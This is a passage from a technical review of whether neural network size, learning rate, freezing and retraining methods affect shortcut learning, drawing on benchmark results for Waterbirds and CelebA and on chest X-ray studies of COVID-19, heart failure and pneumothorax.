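Discarding examples works much better when researchers know which group each example belongs to. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, which left about 5,500 images, or 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. When groups were cut to equal size, larger models had lower worst-group error than small ones on both image datasets, the opposite of the trend under reweighting.

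This is the paper's strongest evidence that size alone isn't the cause, since both methods give the four groups equal influence in the loss.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, trained large networks with ERM and then tried two corrections that left the networks almost unchanged. In the first, they retrained only the classification layer, for instance on data with fewer majority examples. In the second, they kept the whole network and adjusted the threshold that turns its score into a label, using a different threshold for each value of the spurious feature.

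Suppose a bird classifier's score is positive for waterbirds, and a land background lowers the score by 3. A duck that scores 2 on a lake then scores −1 in a forest, and the classifier calls it a landbird. Lowering the threshold for forest images from 0 to −3 corrects the error. The network had the information it needed to classify the duck, but the background shifted the score. Menon and colleagues plotted the scores and found a consistent shift between groups. After correction, increasing network size could improve both average and worst-group error. However, applying the correction requires knowing the background of every new image.

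Kirichenko and colleagues turned the first correction into a simple recipe, last-layer retraining on held-out data with equal groups. They fit the new layer on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. Their comparison with other methods keeps the network fixed, with a 50-layer ResNet for images and BERT for text, both pretrained. In terms of worst-group error, it comes out as follows:

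| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Group labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1% | 53.1% | 34.1% | None |
| ERM on equal-sized groups | 10.9% | 14.4% | 31.1% | Training and validation |
| Group DRO | 8.6% | 11.1% | 22.3% | Training and validation |
| Last-layer retraining | 7.1% | 11.7% | 25.3% | Validation only |

The choice of method changes the worst-group error by about 40 points on CelebA, where Pham and colleagues saw no clear effect of size. Retraining the last layer does raise the average error, from 1.9% to 5.8% on Waterbirds and from 4.7% to 8.7% on CelebA, because the background and the person's gender help predict the label on data like the training data.

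Retraining the last layer can only work if the network has already learned the core feature. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples. It got 61.6% of the worst group wrong, but only 6% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They also stacked digits on top of other pictures, as in the experiments on simplicity bias. When the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the core feature alone. When the digit was a perfect predictor, recovery still worked well for simpler core features such as clothes, but not for photographs of cars and trucks. A few exceptions in the training data seem to be enough for a network to learn the harder feature, even if its original last layer makes little use of it.

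### Group DRO and strong regularisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the training of the whole network. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over the model's parameters, max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

If the loss on blond men is the highest, training concentrates on blond men until another group becomes the worst.

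This method can fail on a large network for the same reason that reweighting does. Once the network has memorised every group, all the losses are near zero, and the largest one is a poor indicator of which features the network uses. Sagawa and colleagues report that in earlier work, group DRO and reweighting helped networks with strong regularisation but not standard networks that reached zero training error. The good results in the table above therefore depend on restricting how closely the network fits its training data, not on making it smaller.

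One might expect group DRO to teach a network better features. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layer after each method:

| Worst-group error on Waterbirds | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.2% | 8.9% |
| Group DRO | 9.4% | 10.0% |

Group DRO's large advantage over ERM disappears once the last layer of both networks is retrained. Across six datasets, no specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Most of the improvement must come from how the last layer weights the features. Strong regularisation also made little difference to the features on most of the datasets, although it matters a great deal for group DRO as a whole.

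Worst-group errors for ERM on Waterbirds vary widely between papers. Izmailov and colleagues report 31.2% and Kirichenko and colleagues report 25.1%, although both used the same 50-layer architecture pretrained on ImageNet. Pham and colleagues report 60.5% for one of their networks. Training details that papers often treat as minor can evidently matter as much as a large change in model size.

### Learning rates and effective capacity

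The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step, is one such detail. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network at a range of rates, generally until each network got every training example right. They then tested most of the networks on data where the spurious feature was unrelated to the label.

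One of their datasets consists of handwritten digits whose colour matches the digit in 97.5% of the training images. The table shows the lowest and highest test accuracy that each network reached across the learning rates:

| Network | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | 72.7% | 76.1% | 3.4 points |
| Plain convolutional network | 88.2% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
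| ResNet, 18 layers | 68.3% | 91.5% | 23.2 points |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 55.7% | 86.4% | 30.7 points |
| Wide ResNet, 101 layers | 61.6% | 85.3% | 23.6 points |

At their best rates, all three ResNets beat the simpler, fully connected network by at least nine points, but at their worst rates the fully connected network would appear more robust. The ranking of the ResNets is just as uncertain, because the 50-layer network reached 93.1% with a different optimisation method, higher than any result in the table.

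Barsbey and colleagues conclude that the learning rate matters more as networks become more expressive. The table only partly supports this, since the largest network varied less than the 50-layer one. They also tested the 50-layer ResNet only up to a learning rate of 0.1, but the other two ResNets up to 0.25, so the differences are not strictly comparable.

Their explanation is that a high learning rate makes a network's scores grow quickly, while it is still relying on the shortcut. It then makes very confident mistakes on the minority, and these come to dominate the loss. Suppose the network follows the colour on every image, and its score has size *k*. With the logistic loss for two classes, each majority example has a loss of ln(1 + *e*^(−*k*)) and each minority example ln(1 + *e*^*k*). If the minority makes up 2.5% of the data, its share of the total loss is:

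| Size of score *k* | Loss per majority example | Loss per minority example | Minority share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 95% |

At *k* = 5, almost all the learning comes from the minority, even though the groups are unlabelled. This resembles reweighting, but it happens before the network can memorise the exceptions. In line with this explanation, networks were more accurate on the test data if the minority had at some point made up a larger share of the loss in a training batch.

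High learning rates also made networks easier to compress. The researchers measured compressibility by deleting between 10% and 90% of a network's parameters and averaging the share of test accuracy it kept. For the 18-layer ResNet on coloured digits, this average ranged from 0.25 to 0.77 across learning rates. A network that keeps its accuracy after heavy deletion uses less of its capacity than its parameter count suggests, so one possible interpretation is that low effective capacity protects against shortcuts.

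The rest of the data makes that conclusion doubtful. Compressibility and robustness often rise together, but a network can have one without the other. On digits paired with photographs, Barsbey and colleagues also tried a method that searches for solutions where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. With some settings, it produced networks more compressible than any from the learning-rate experiment (0.77 compared with at most 0.69). But none of its networks exceeded 34.1% accuracy, while the best learning rate gave 47.5%.

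The effect of learning rate was also modest in the most realistic test, which used a pretrained transformer on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%, so even at the best learning rate the model misclassified more than half of the worst group. Last-layer retraining and group DRO reduce the error much further when group labels are available.

### Restricting the correction instead of the network

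Another way to limit capacity is to keep a large network but allow only a small change to it. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, do this without group labels, in four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data.
2. Run it on the other 20%, and give more weight to examples where it assigned a low probability to the correct label.
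3. Find the few directions along which the features of these weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the network's scores that can use only those directions.

The rank of the correction is the number of directions it uses. A 50-layer ResNet represents each image with 2,048 numbers, so an unrestricted correction could use 2,048 directions. In five of the seven datasets examined, fewer than 0.5% of the available directions contained over 95% of the weighted variation.

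On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 30.9% for ERM, 18.0% after an unrestricted correction and 9.9% after the low-rank one. The error after the unrestricted correction also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points instead of 0.1. The low-rank version did better on all five datasets in this comparison. It reduced the worst-group error from 42.4% to 17.2% on CelebA, but only from 33.6% to 30.3% on MultiNLI.

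Restricting capacity clearly helps here, and a synthetic experiment shows that the choice of directions is essential. Gourabathina and colleagues built data in which each of several minority groups needed its own direction. Worst-group accuracy recovered fully only when the correction had at least as many directions as there were groups, since with fewer, some groups were left uncorrected. When they chose directions by the ordinary variation in the data, ignoring the network's mistakes, the correction didn't help, however many directions it had.

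The method cannot supply a core feature that the network never learned. The main comparisons also don't directly test whether a smaller network would have needed less correction, since they keep the network the same size for each dataset.

### What these benchmarks leave out

Each task has one known spurious feature. Most of the successful methods use labels for that feature to train the model or to choose among trained models. When Gourabathina and colleagues reran last-layer retraining without group labels, its worst-group error on CelebA was 26.3%, compared with 11.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues used the labels.

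Knowing some of the groups may not be enough either. Gourabathina and colleagues compared methods on records of patients with heart disease. They chose each method's settings using age but not sex, then measured accuracy on every combination of the two. Of the 15 alternatives to ERM, 13 had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM.

The smallest groups also contain few images. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and some of its labels are wrong. A trend with model size on such a dataset may depend heavily on how the networks treat a few dozen images.

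The benchmarks take their test photographs from the same collections as their training photographs and change only the mix of groups, so the results do not show how well larger networks perform on photographs from an unfamiliar camera. The networks are also small by current standards. The deepest image network that Pham and colleagues tested has about 60 million parameters.

For medicine, the most important limitation of these experiments may be that their images resemble the ones used in pretraining. ImageNet contains many photographs of birds, so a larger pretrained network may already be better at recognising birds before it is trained on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues point out that satellite images and chest X-rays look nothing like ImageNet photographs, and that a network has to learn the relevant features from the new data. For such images, networks with random starting weights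 may be the better guide to the effect of model size, and Pham and colleagues found almost no effect in either direction for those networks.

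## Chest X-rays: deep, shallow and linear classifiers compared

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained deep networks to recognise the disease on chest X-rays and reported almost perfect results. DeGrave and colleagues (preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2021) suspected that such networks relied on shortcuts. To check whether too much model capacity was the cause, they compared a deep network with a shallower one and a linear classifier, and tested all three on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

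### Two datasets with a near-perfect shortcut

Many published networks were trained on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design in their Dataset I. The COVID-19 X-rays came from GitHub-COVID, a repository of images gathered from scientific articles and websites, and the rest came from a single US hospital. For Dataset II, they took both groups of X-rays from the same region of Spain, hoping the sources would differ less.

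| Dataset | Source | Films | With COVID-19 | Beam from front to back | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | GitHub-COVID | 408 | 312 | 26.0% | 35.8% |
| I | ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 0 | 40.0% | 43.5% |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 1,596 | 58.1% | 43.2% |
| II | PadChest | 96,270 | 0 | 4.7% | 50.9% |

DeGrave and colleagues' main model was DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it on each dataset in turn and tested it on both, using five random splits of the data. In the preprint, they report that the network trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.995 on internal test data and 0.70 on Dataset II. The network trained on Dataset II had an average AUC of 0.992 internally and 0.76 on Dataset I. The networks therefore lost 60% and 47% of their above-chance performance when tested on the other dataset, in line with the loss of about half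 mentioned earlier.

The two datasets also define COVID-19 differently. Films printed in articles tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the Spanish patients labeled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. When DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the external AUC rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

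The figures in the table may explain why some cues failed to carry over. For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between how often the cue appears in the two classes. In Dataset II, ranking films by beam direction alone would give 0.5 + (0.581 − 0.047)/2 = 0.77. In Dataset I, the same ranking would give about 0.43, because front-to-back films are more common there among patients without COVID-19. A network that learned this cue from the Spanish films would do worse than chance if it used the cue alone on the American films.

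In both datasets, the share of women is 7.7 percentage points lower in the COVID-19 source. This fits the suggestion by DeGrave and colleagues that sex could be a shortcut that still works in external testing. But sex could not account for much, because it would give an AUC of only about 0.54 on its own. The patient's position in the frame may contribute more, as they found that it differs between the sources in a similar way in both datasets.

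### Evidence that the network used the shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to look for the features behind the predictions. They began with saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributes to the output compared with reference X-rays. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side, arrows added for publication, the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

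Saliency maps show which pixels matter, but not what about them matters. The researchers therefore trained two image generators, one to make X-rays without COVID-19 look as if they came from the COVID-19 group and one to do the reverse. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, so the changes must have included most of what the classifiers relied on. Because the generators changed the lungs and borders together, this test cannot separate their effects.

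Editing one feature at a time gives clearer evidence. The marker swap described earlier raised the negative film's predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. It lowered the positive film's log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a 99% chance of COVID-19, so the network also used other features, whether or not they were real signs of the disease. Moving the shoulders of a negative film into the top corners, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 films, raised the predicted odds several hundredfold, but the prediction stayed negative.

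### Two simpler models

DeGrave and colleagues then trained two models that they considered lower in capacity. One was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 with eight layers of weights. The other was a logistic regression on 1,024 frozen features from a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet. They trained both on each dataset, which gave four results:

| Model | Internal AUC | External AUC | Gap | Share of above-chance AUC lost |
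|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, trained on Dataset I | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 60% |
| DenseNet-121, trained on Dataset II | 0.992 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Simpler models | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.43 | All |
| | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 53% |
| | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 81% |
| | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 72% |

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that simpler models did not narrow the gap between internal and external AUC. A simpler model does have the smallest gap in the table, but only because its internal AUC was so low. The external AUCs support their conclusion better, since none of the simpler models exceeded 0.70, the lower of the two DenseNet results.

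Small differences in the table deserve little weight. When the researchers trained DenseNet-121 to predict only COVID-19, instead of COVID-19 and 14 other findings, its AUC fell from 0.998 on internal data to 0.62 on external data in one direction, and from 0.990 to 0.74 in the other. These external AUCs differ by up to 0.08 from those of the version trained on all the findings, though the change has almost nothing to do with capacity.

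The label "lower capacity" is also doubtful for AlexNet. It is shallower than DenseNet-121 but has about 60 million parameters, compared with about 8 million. One AlexNet layer connects 9,216 values to 4,096 units and has 37.7 million weights, more than four times as many as all of DenseNet-121. AlexNet also started from random weights, as noted earlier, so the comparison changed depth, parameter count and pretraining at once.

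The logistic regression has far fewer adjustable values, with 1,024 weights and an intercept for the COVID-19 output, but its inputs are features that a deep network extracts from the film. DeGrave and colleagues chose deep features because an individual pixel does not show the same part of the body in every film. ImageNet training teaches a network to respond to shapes, edges and textures, and a printed letter or a bright border is probably easy to detect from such features.

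The test is therefore good evidence that switching to an older network or a linear classifier on standard features would not have made COVID-19 detection reliable. It is much weaker evidence about model capacity in general.

### No exceptions to memorise

DeGrave and colleagues took the idea that capacity might matter from Sagawa and colleagues. They suggest that their own result differed because their COVID-19 models used ERM, whereas Sagawa and colleagues focused on reweighted training. This explanation fits the experiments on faces and birds, in which small networks did better on minority groups only under reweighting.

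The composition of the data suggests a more basic reason. What follows is an inference from the number of films in each group, and DeGrave and colleagues did not test it. In the theory of Sagawa and colleagues, extra parameters do harm by letting a model follow the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions. In Dataset II there are no exceptions:

| Dataset II | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
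| BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 0 |
| PadChest | 0 | 96,270 |

A model that uses only the source of the film is right every time, so it has no exceptions to memorise. A model that uses only the lungs would have to memorise every film on which the signs of disease are misleading, or about 15,600 films at the 15.9% error rate of the earlier counting example. Relying on the source is therefore preferable even for a model with no spare parameters, and adding parameters cannot strengthen that preference by making exceptions easier to memorise.

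Reweighting the four groups would not have helped either, because two of them contain no X-rays. Balancing the two classes would have been possible, but the source would still have predicted the label perfectly. Repeating the experiment with reweighting would therefore not have tested the theory.

Dataset I is in nearly the same situation. Of the 408 films in GitHub-COVID, 96 do not show COVID-19, so at most 96 of 112,528 films contradict the source rule. These exceptions all come from GitHub-COVID, since no film from the American hospital shows COVID-19.

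Perfect confounding also defeats many remedies. DeGrave and colleagues point out that some methods for adapting to new hospitals force a network to ignore the source of a film. If the source perfectly predicts the diagnosis in the training data, such a method makes the network ignore the diagnosis too. Joseph Janizek, who co-wrote the study, said of mitigation techniques more broadly that they can work when the association is less severe, but not when it is perfect (University of Washington Allen School news, 2021).

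Capacity could still matter in other ways. A model too simple to detect a film's source could not use it as a shortcut, and a more capable model might learn signs of disease as well as the shortcut. To test the memorisation argument, researchers would need some exceptions in both directions. For instance, they could take a tenth of the COVID-19 films from the mostly negative hospital and some of the negative films from the other source. They could then vary the width of one network and compare ERM with reweighting.

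### Freezing features from an unbiased task

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) also studied perfect confounding, but in their experiments limiting the trainable part of the network helped. The task was to recognise congestive heart failure in X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one US hospital.

The researchers created each shortcut by selecting patients. In one training set, everyone with heart failure was at least 63 years old and everyone without it was younger. They did the same for sex, body mass index (BMI), race and the presence of a pacemaker. The 111 test patients came from the same hospital, but among them heart failure was not correlated with any of these attributes. A loss of performance was therefore unlikely to come from a new scanner or a different kind of patient, which is a major advantage over the COVID-19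 comparison.

Networks could easily detect most of the attributes. A DenseNet-121 trained to recognise sex reached an AUC of 0.96, and one trained to recognise a BMI of 30 or more reached 0.91. Larger training sets did not prevent the shortcut. Making sex match the pneumonia label in training reduced the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 in one public collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 in another.

Jabbour and colleagues then compared four ways of training DenseNet-121 on the biased heart failure data. All began with ImageNet weights, and three added pretraining on the two public X-ray collections. In two of these, the researchers froze everything except the last layer before training on the biased data. In one of the frozen versions, they first trained the whole network to recognise pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, using data in which pneumonia was unrelated to the attribute. The table gives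 the AUC for heart failure on the unbiased test patients:

| Pretraining | Layers trained on biased data | Age | Sex | BMI | Race | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | All | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Plus public X-rays | All | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Plus public X-rays | Last only | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Plus public X-rays and pneumonia task | Last only | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

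From the top row to the bottom, the AUC rises by an average of 0.22. Only the step from the second row to the third isolates the effect of the number of trainable layers, and it adds 0.05. Pretraining on X-rays adds 0.13, and the pneumonia task adds 0.03. With only 111 test patients, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.1, so these shares are imprecise, but they suggest that better features mattered more than freezing them.

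The shortcut also remained after the treatment. Jabbour and colleagues measured how well each model's heart failure score predicted the attribute. For sex, this AUC fell from 0.92 with full training to 0.84 with the best method. That model's score still predicted the patient's sex better than it predicted heart failure (AUC 0.73).

Jabbour and colleagues also varied how much of the network was trainable while keeping the pretraining and the data the same. This is the cleanest test of capacity in these chest X-ray studies. Performance on the unbiased patients generally fell as they went from training only the last layer to training more blocks of layers. For some attributes, however, training every layer worked better than training three blocks. They suspect that the fully trainable network needed more time to fit the data. If so, it had not yet learned the shortcut as thoroughly, and longer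 training would probably have made it worse.

### Why a small trainable layer helped

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the last layer has enough capacity to learn the diagnosis but not enough to overfit to the bias. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the fact that the layer has 1,024 weights and the biased training sets contained between 479 and 757 patients. A linear classifier with more inputs than examples can generally fit any set of labels, so the last layer was probably overparameterised.

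A better explanation is that freezing the earlier layers limits the information that reaches the last one. Features learned for detecting pneumonia describe the lungs well but age or body fat less clearly. A linear layer can use an attribute only to the extent that the frozen features encode it. Training the earlier layers on biased data would let the network learn to detect the attribute much better.

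An artificial shortcut provides a way to check this. Jabbour and colleagues smoothed each film with one of two slightly different blurring filters and made the choice of filter match the diagnosis in training. They used three pairs of filters, which a network could tell apart with AUCs of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.98. This let them keep the same patients in every training set. The table again gives the AUC for heart failure:

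| Pretraining | Layers trained on biased data | Hard to detect | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | All | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Plus public X-rays | All | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Plus public X-rays | Last only | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Plus public X-rays and pneumonia task | Last only | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Without any shortcut in the training data, the AUC was 0.82. When the filters were hard to tell apart, a network pretrained on X-rays matched this AUC with all its layers trainable, and freezing layers gave no benefit. With easier shortcuts, freezing helped a little, but much of the drop in AUC remained.

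The researchers then made the choice of filter correlate with pneumonia too, so that the pretraining task had the same shortcut. When the correlations were strong, the frozen network lost most of its advantage on the moderate and easy shortcuts and performed almost as badly as full training from ImageNet weights. The number of trainable weights had not changed, so a small last layer was not enough to protect the network, and the protection must have come from what the frozen features encoded.

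This also explains the difference from the COVID-19 study. The logistic regression of DeGrave and colleagues and the frozen networks of Jabbour and colleagues had the same architecture, with 1,024 inputs to the last layer. DeGrave's inputs came from a network trained on everyday photographs, and nothing in that training favoured the lungs over the letters beside them. Jabbour's came from a network trained on a related medical task without the shortcut. The shortcuts also differed, and the source of a film may be easier to detect than a patient's age, so the comparison is informative but not a controlled experiment.

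### Frozen ImageNet features at unseen hospitals

A third COVID-19 study supports the view that freezing alone offers little protection. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) froze nearly all of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained only two new layers and the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passed between layers. Together these had 184,000 trainable parameters, a small fraction of the network.

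Ben Ahmed and colleagues also removed several obvious cues. They avoided a collection of X-rays from small children with pneumonia, which earlier studies had often compared with X-rays from adults with COVID-19, because a classifier could separate the two groups by ribcage size. They also preferred raw images to pictures from articles, and cropped each X-ray to the area around the lungs. The task was to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, with one source for each class in training.

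| Sources of training films | AUC, same sources | AUC, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 from Germany, pneumonia from the US | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Both from the Valencia region of Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so the model was probably using a cue whose correlation with the label was reversed at the new hospitals. The result was somewhat better when both classes came from one region, as DeGrave and colleagues had also found.

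Ben Ahmed and colleagues also trained versions with two more layers unfrozen, and versions based on another network, VGG-16. All of these performed well on films from the training sources. But they tested only the mostly frozen ResNet-50 on unseen sources, so the study doesn't show whether a larger trainable part would have done worse there.

A small amount of new data made more difference. After further training on 80 COVID-19 films and 80 pneumonia films from two of the unseen sources, the model became more accurate on those sources. But each class again came from its own source, so the model may have learned to tell the two sources apart rather than to recognise the disease. Ben Ahmed and colleagues used heat maps of the regions important to the model's predictions to check this, but the results were inconclusive.

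### Networks of different depth

Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020), in *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning*, recommend smaller networks for small COVID-19 datasets, arguing that larger ones are more likely to overfit. They compared networks with 18, 50 and 121 layers, a specialised network called COVID-Net, and a small one with eight convolutional layers. They collected 447 X-rays at a hospital in Turin and combined them with public datasets in various ways.

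The paper's main evidence for its recommendation is a fall in the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick patients divided by the odds of one in healthy patients. It was 123 for the 18-layer network, 73 for the 50-layer network and 87 for the 121-layer network. When errors are rare, a few more can produce differences this large. On a test set with 90 sick and 90 healthy patients, like the paper's, a model with 11 missed cases and 5 false alarms has a ratio of 122. Three more false alarms reduce it to 74.

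There is also a problem with the figures for the 18-layer network. Half of the 90 healthy patients in that test came from Turin, and the same network cleared only 24% of the healthy Turin patients when tested on that hospital alone. Even if it cleared all the other healthy patients, it would have cleared at most 62% of the 90, but Tartaglione and colleagues report 94%. The test sets may have differed from their description, but the odds ratio of 123 depends on that 94%.

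In any case, these tests used films from the training sources. For the question of shortcuts, the more relevant result comes from three networks that Tartaglione and colleagues trained on the public repository of COVID-19 images from articles and websites, then tested in Turin:

| Network | AUC, same repository | AUC, Turin |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| COVID-Net | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

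The 18-layer and 121-layer networks performed similarly at the new hospital. The gaps between their internal and external results are imprecise because the internal test set contained only 15 films. At a threshold of 0.5, the deeper network classified 93% of healthy Turin patients as having COVID-19 and the shallower one did so for 80%, but the deeper network missed fewer patients with the disease.

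The smallest network showed no advantage either. Trained and tested on Turin films, it had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy patients) of 0.61, compared with 0.67 for an 18-layer network pretrained on other chest X-rays. Tartaglione and colleagues conclude that going below 18 layers brought no relevant benefit. Their advice against large networks may be sound for a few hundred films, but their external results do not show that smaller networks avoid shortcuts.

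### Newer pretrained networks

More recent work has replaced ImageNet features with features from networks pretrained on large medical collections. This changes the inputs to a linear classifier in the way that helped Jabbour and colleagues, but the pretraining data may contain its own shortcuts. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that such pretraining does not solve the problem, because nothing stops a classifier on top of a pretrained network from using a feature that is visible in the image and correlated with the label.

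The usual example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. A classifier that looks for the drain finds patients who have already been treated. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested linear classifiers on a frozen 50-layer network trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without. For comparison, they cite an earlier DenseNet-121 trained on the same collection, which had AUCs of 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

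On these figures, the linear classifier depended less on drains and did better on the untreated patients, who matter most. But the two studies may have used different test films and drain labels, which could also explain the difference. Pedersen and colleagues relied partly on automatic drain labels, and when they inspected five films labelled as having no drain, they found drains in three.

They also attached linear classifiers to 16 earlier points in the network to see where its predictions became confident. On the pneumothorax X-rays, confidence rose sharply only in the later layers, and it was higher for healthy patients with a drain than for those without. This is indirect evidence of a shortcut. Confidence was measured as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, so it does not distinguish a confident "disease" from a confident "no disease".

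The experiment follows Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), who planted artificial shortcuts in medical images for *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Boland and colleagues found that noise spread over the whole image affected the early layers, while a small red square affected the later ones. If real scanner noise behaves like the planted noise, this may help explain why cropping and freezing had so little effect for Ben Ahmed and colleagues. Cropping removes letters at the edge of a film but leaves its texture, and the early layers of a frozen network would still pass on information about that texture.

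Boland and colleagues train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut, then train a "student" on the large biased set while pushing its predictions at several depths toward the teacher's. They recommend a compact teacher, even for a larger student, because a large network would overfit the small clean set. In many cases the student performed about as well as a network trained entirely on unbiased data. Their compact teacher, AlexNet, is again small only in depth, with several times as many parameters as ResNet-18, one of the students it guided. The benefit comes from the teacher's clean training data, as it did with the pneumonia task of Jabbour and colleagues.

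Pedersen and colleagues also describe a comparison by Rafferty and Rajan, who tested networks across four large public chest X-ray collections. No architecture was consistently robust to the change of collection, though one could still have done better than the others on average. Rafferty and Rajan attribute the failures mainly to the datasets.

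## Other medical images: does the gap persist across architectures?

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues shows how much the training data alone can change the gap. All its pneumonia classifiers were DenseNet-121 networks with about 7 million parameters, so it cannot show whether a smaller network would have done better. Later studies of X-rays, endoscopy, heart scans and tissue slides compared architectures, but only some tested the networks on images from other hospitals.

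### One network, different training data

Zech and colleagues used films from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there, 0.717 at the NIH and 0.756 in Indiana. Across all their networks, internal performance was significantly higher than external in three of five comparisons.

The network trained on films from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an internal AUC of 0.931 on the pooled films, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone, about the same as networks trained at each hospital separately. Its much higher AUC on the pooled films probably came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients, a third of whom had pneumonia, as more likely to have it than the NIH's.

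To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, but they varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. In the table, the AUC for the hospital alone is calculated from the pneumonia rates, and the other AUCs are their measurements.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, internal AUC | Network, AUC in Indiana |
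|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.26 with the same architecture and number of films. Most of the increase came from higher internal scores. The AUC in Indiana also fell, from 0.732 to 0.641, but the confidence intervals overlap because Indiana had so few pneumonia cases.

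Confounds can also arise within a single hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test films from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a cue for the disease. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

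Removing such cues by hand would be difficult. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the metal marker in the corner would leave many other cues.

### Sixteen networks without an external test

Bressem, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing different deep learning architectures for classification of chest radiographs*, trained sixteen convolutional networks, from the eight-layer AlexNet to a 201-layer DenseNet. The task was to recognise five findings in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. AUCs pooled over the findings ranged from 0.83 to 0.88. (The abstract puts the top of the range at 0.89, which matches an earlier baseline rather than any of the sixteen.)

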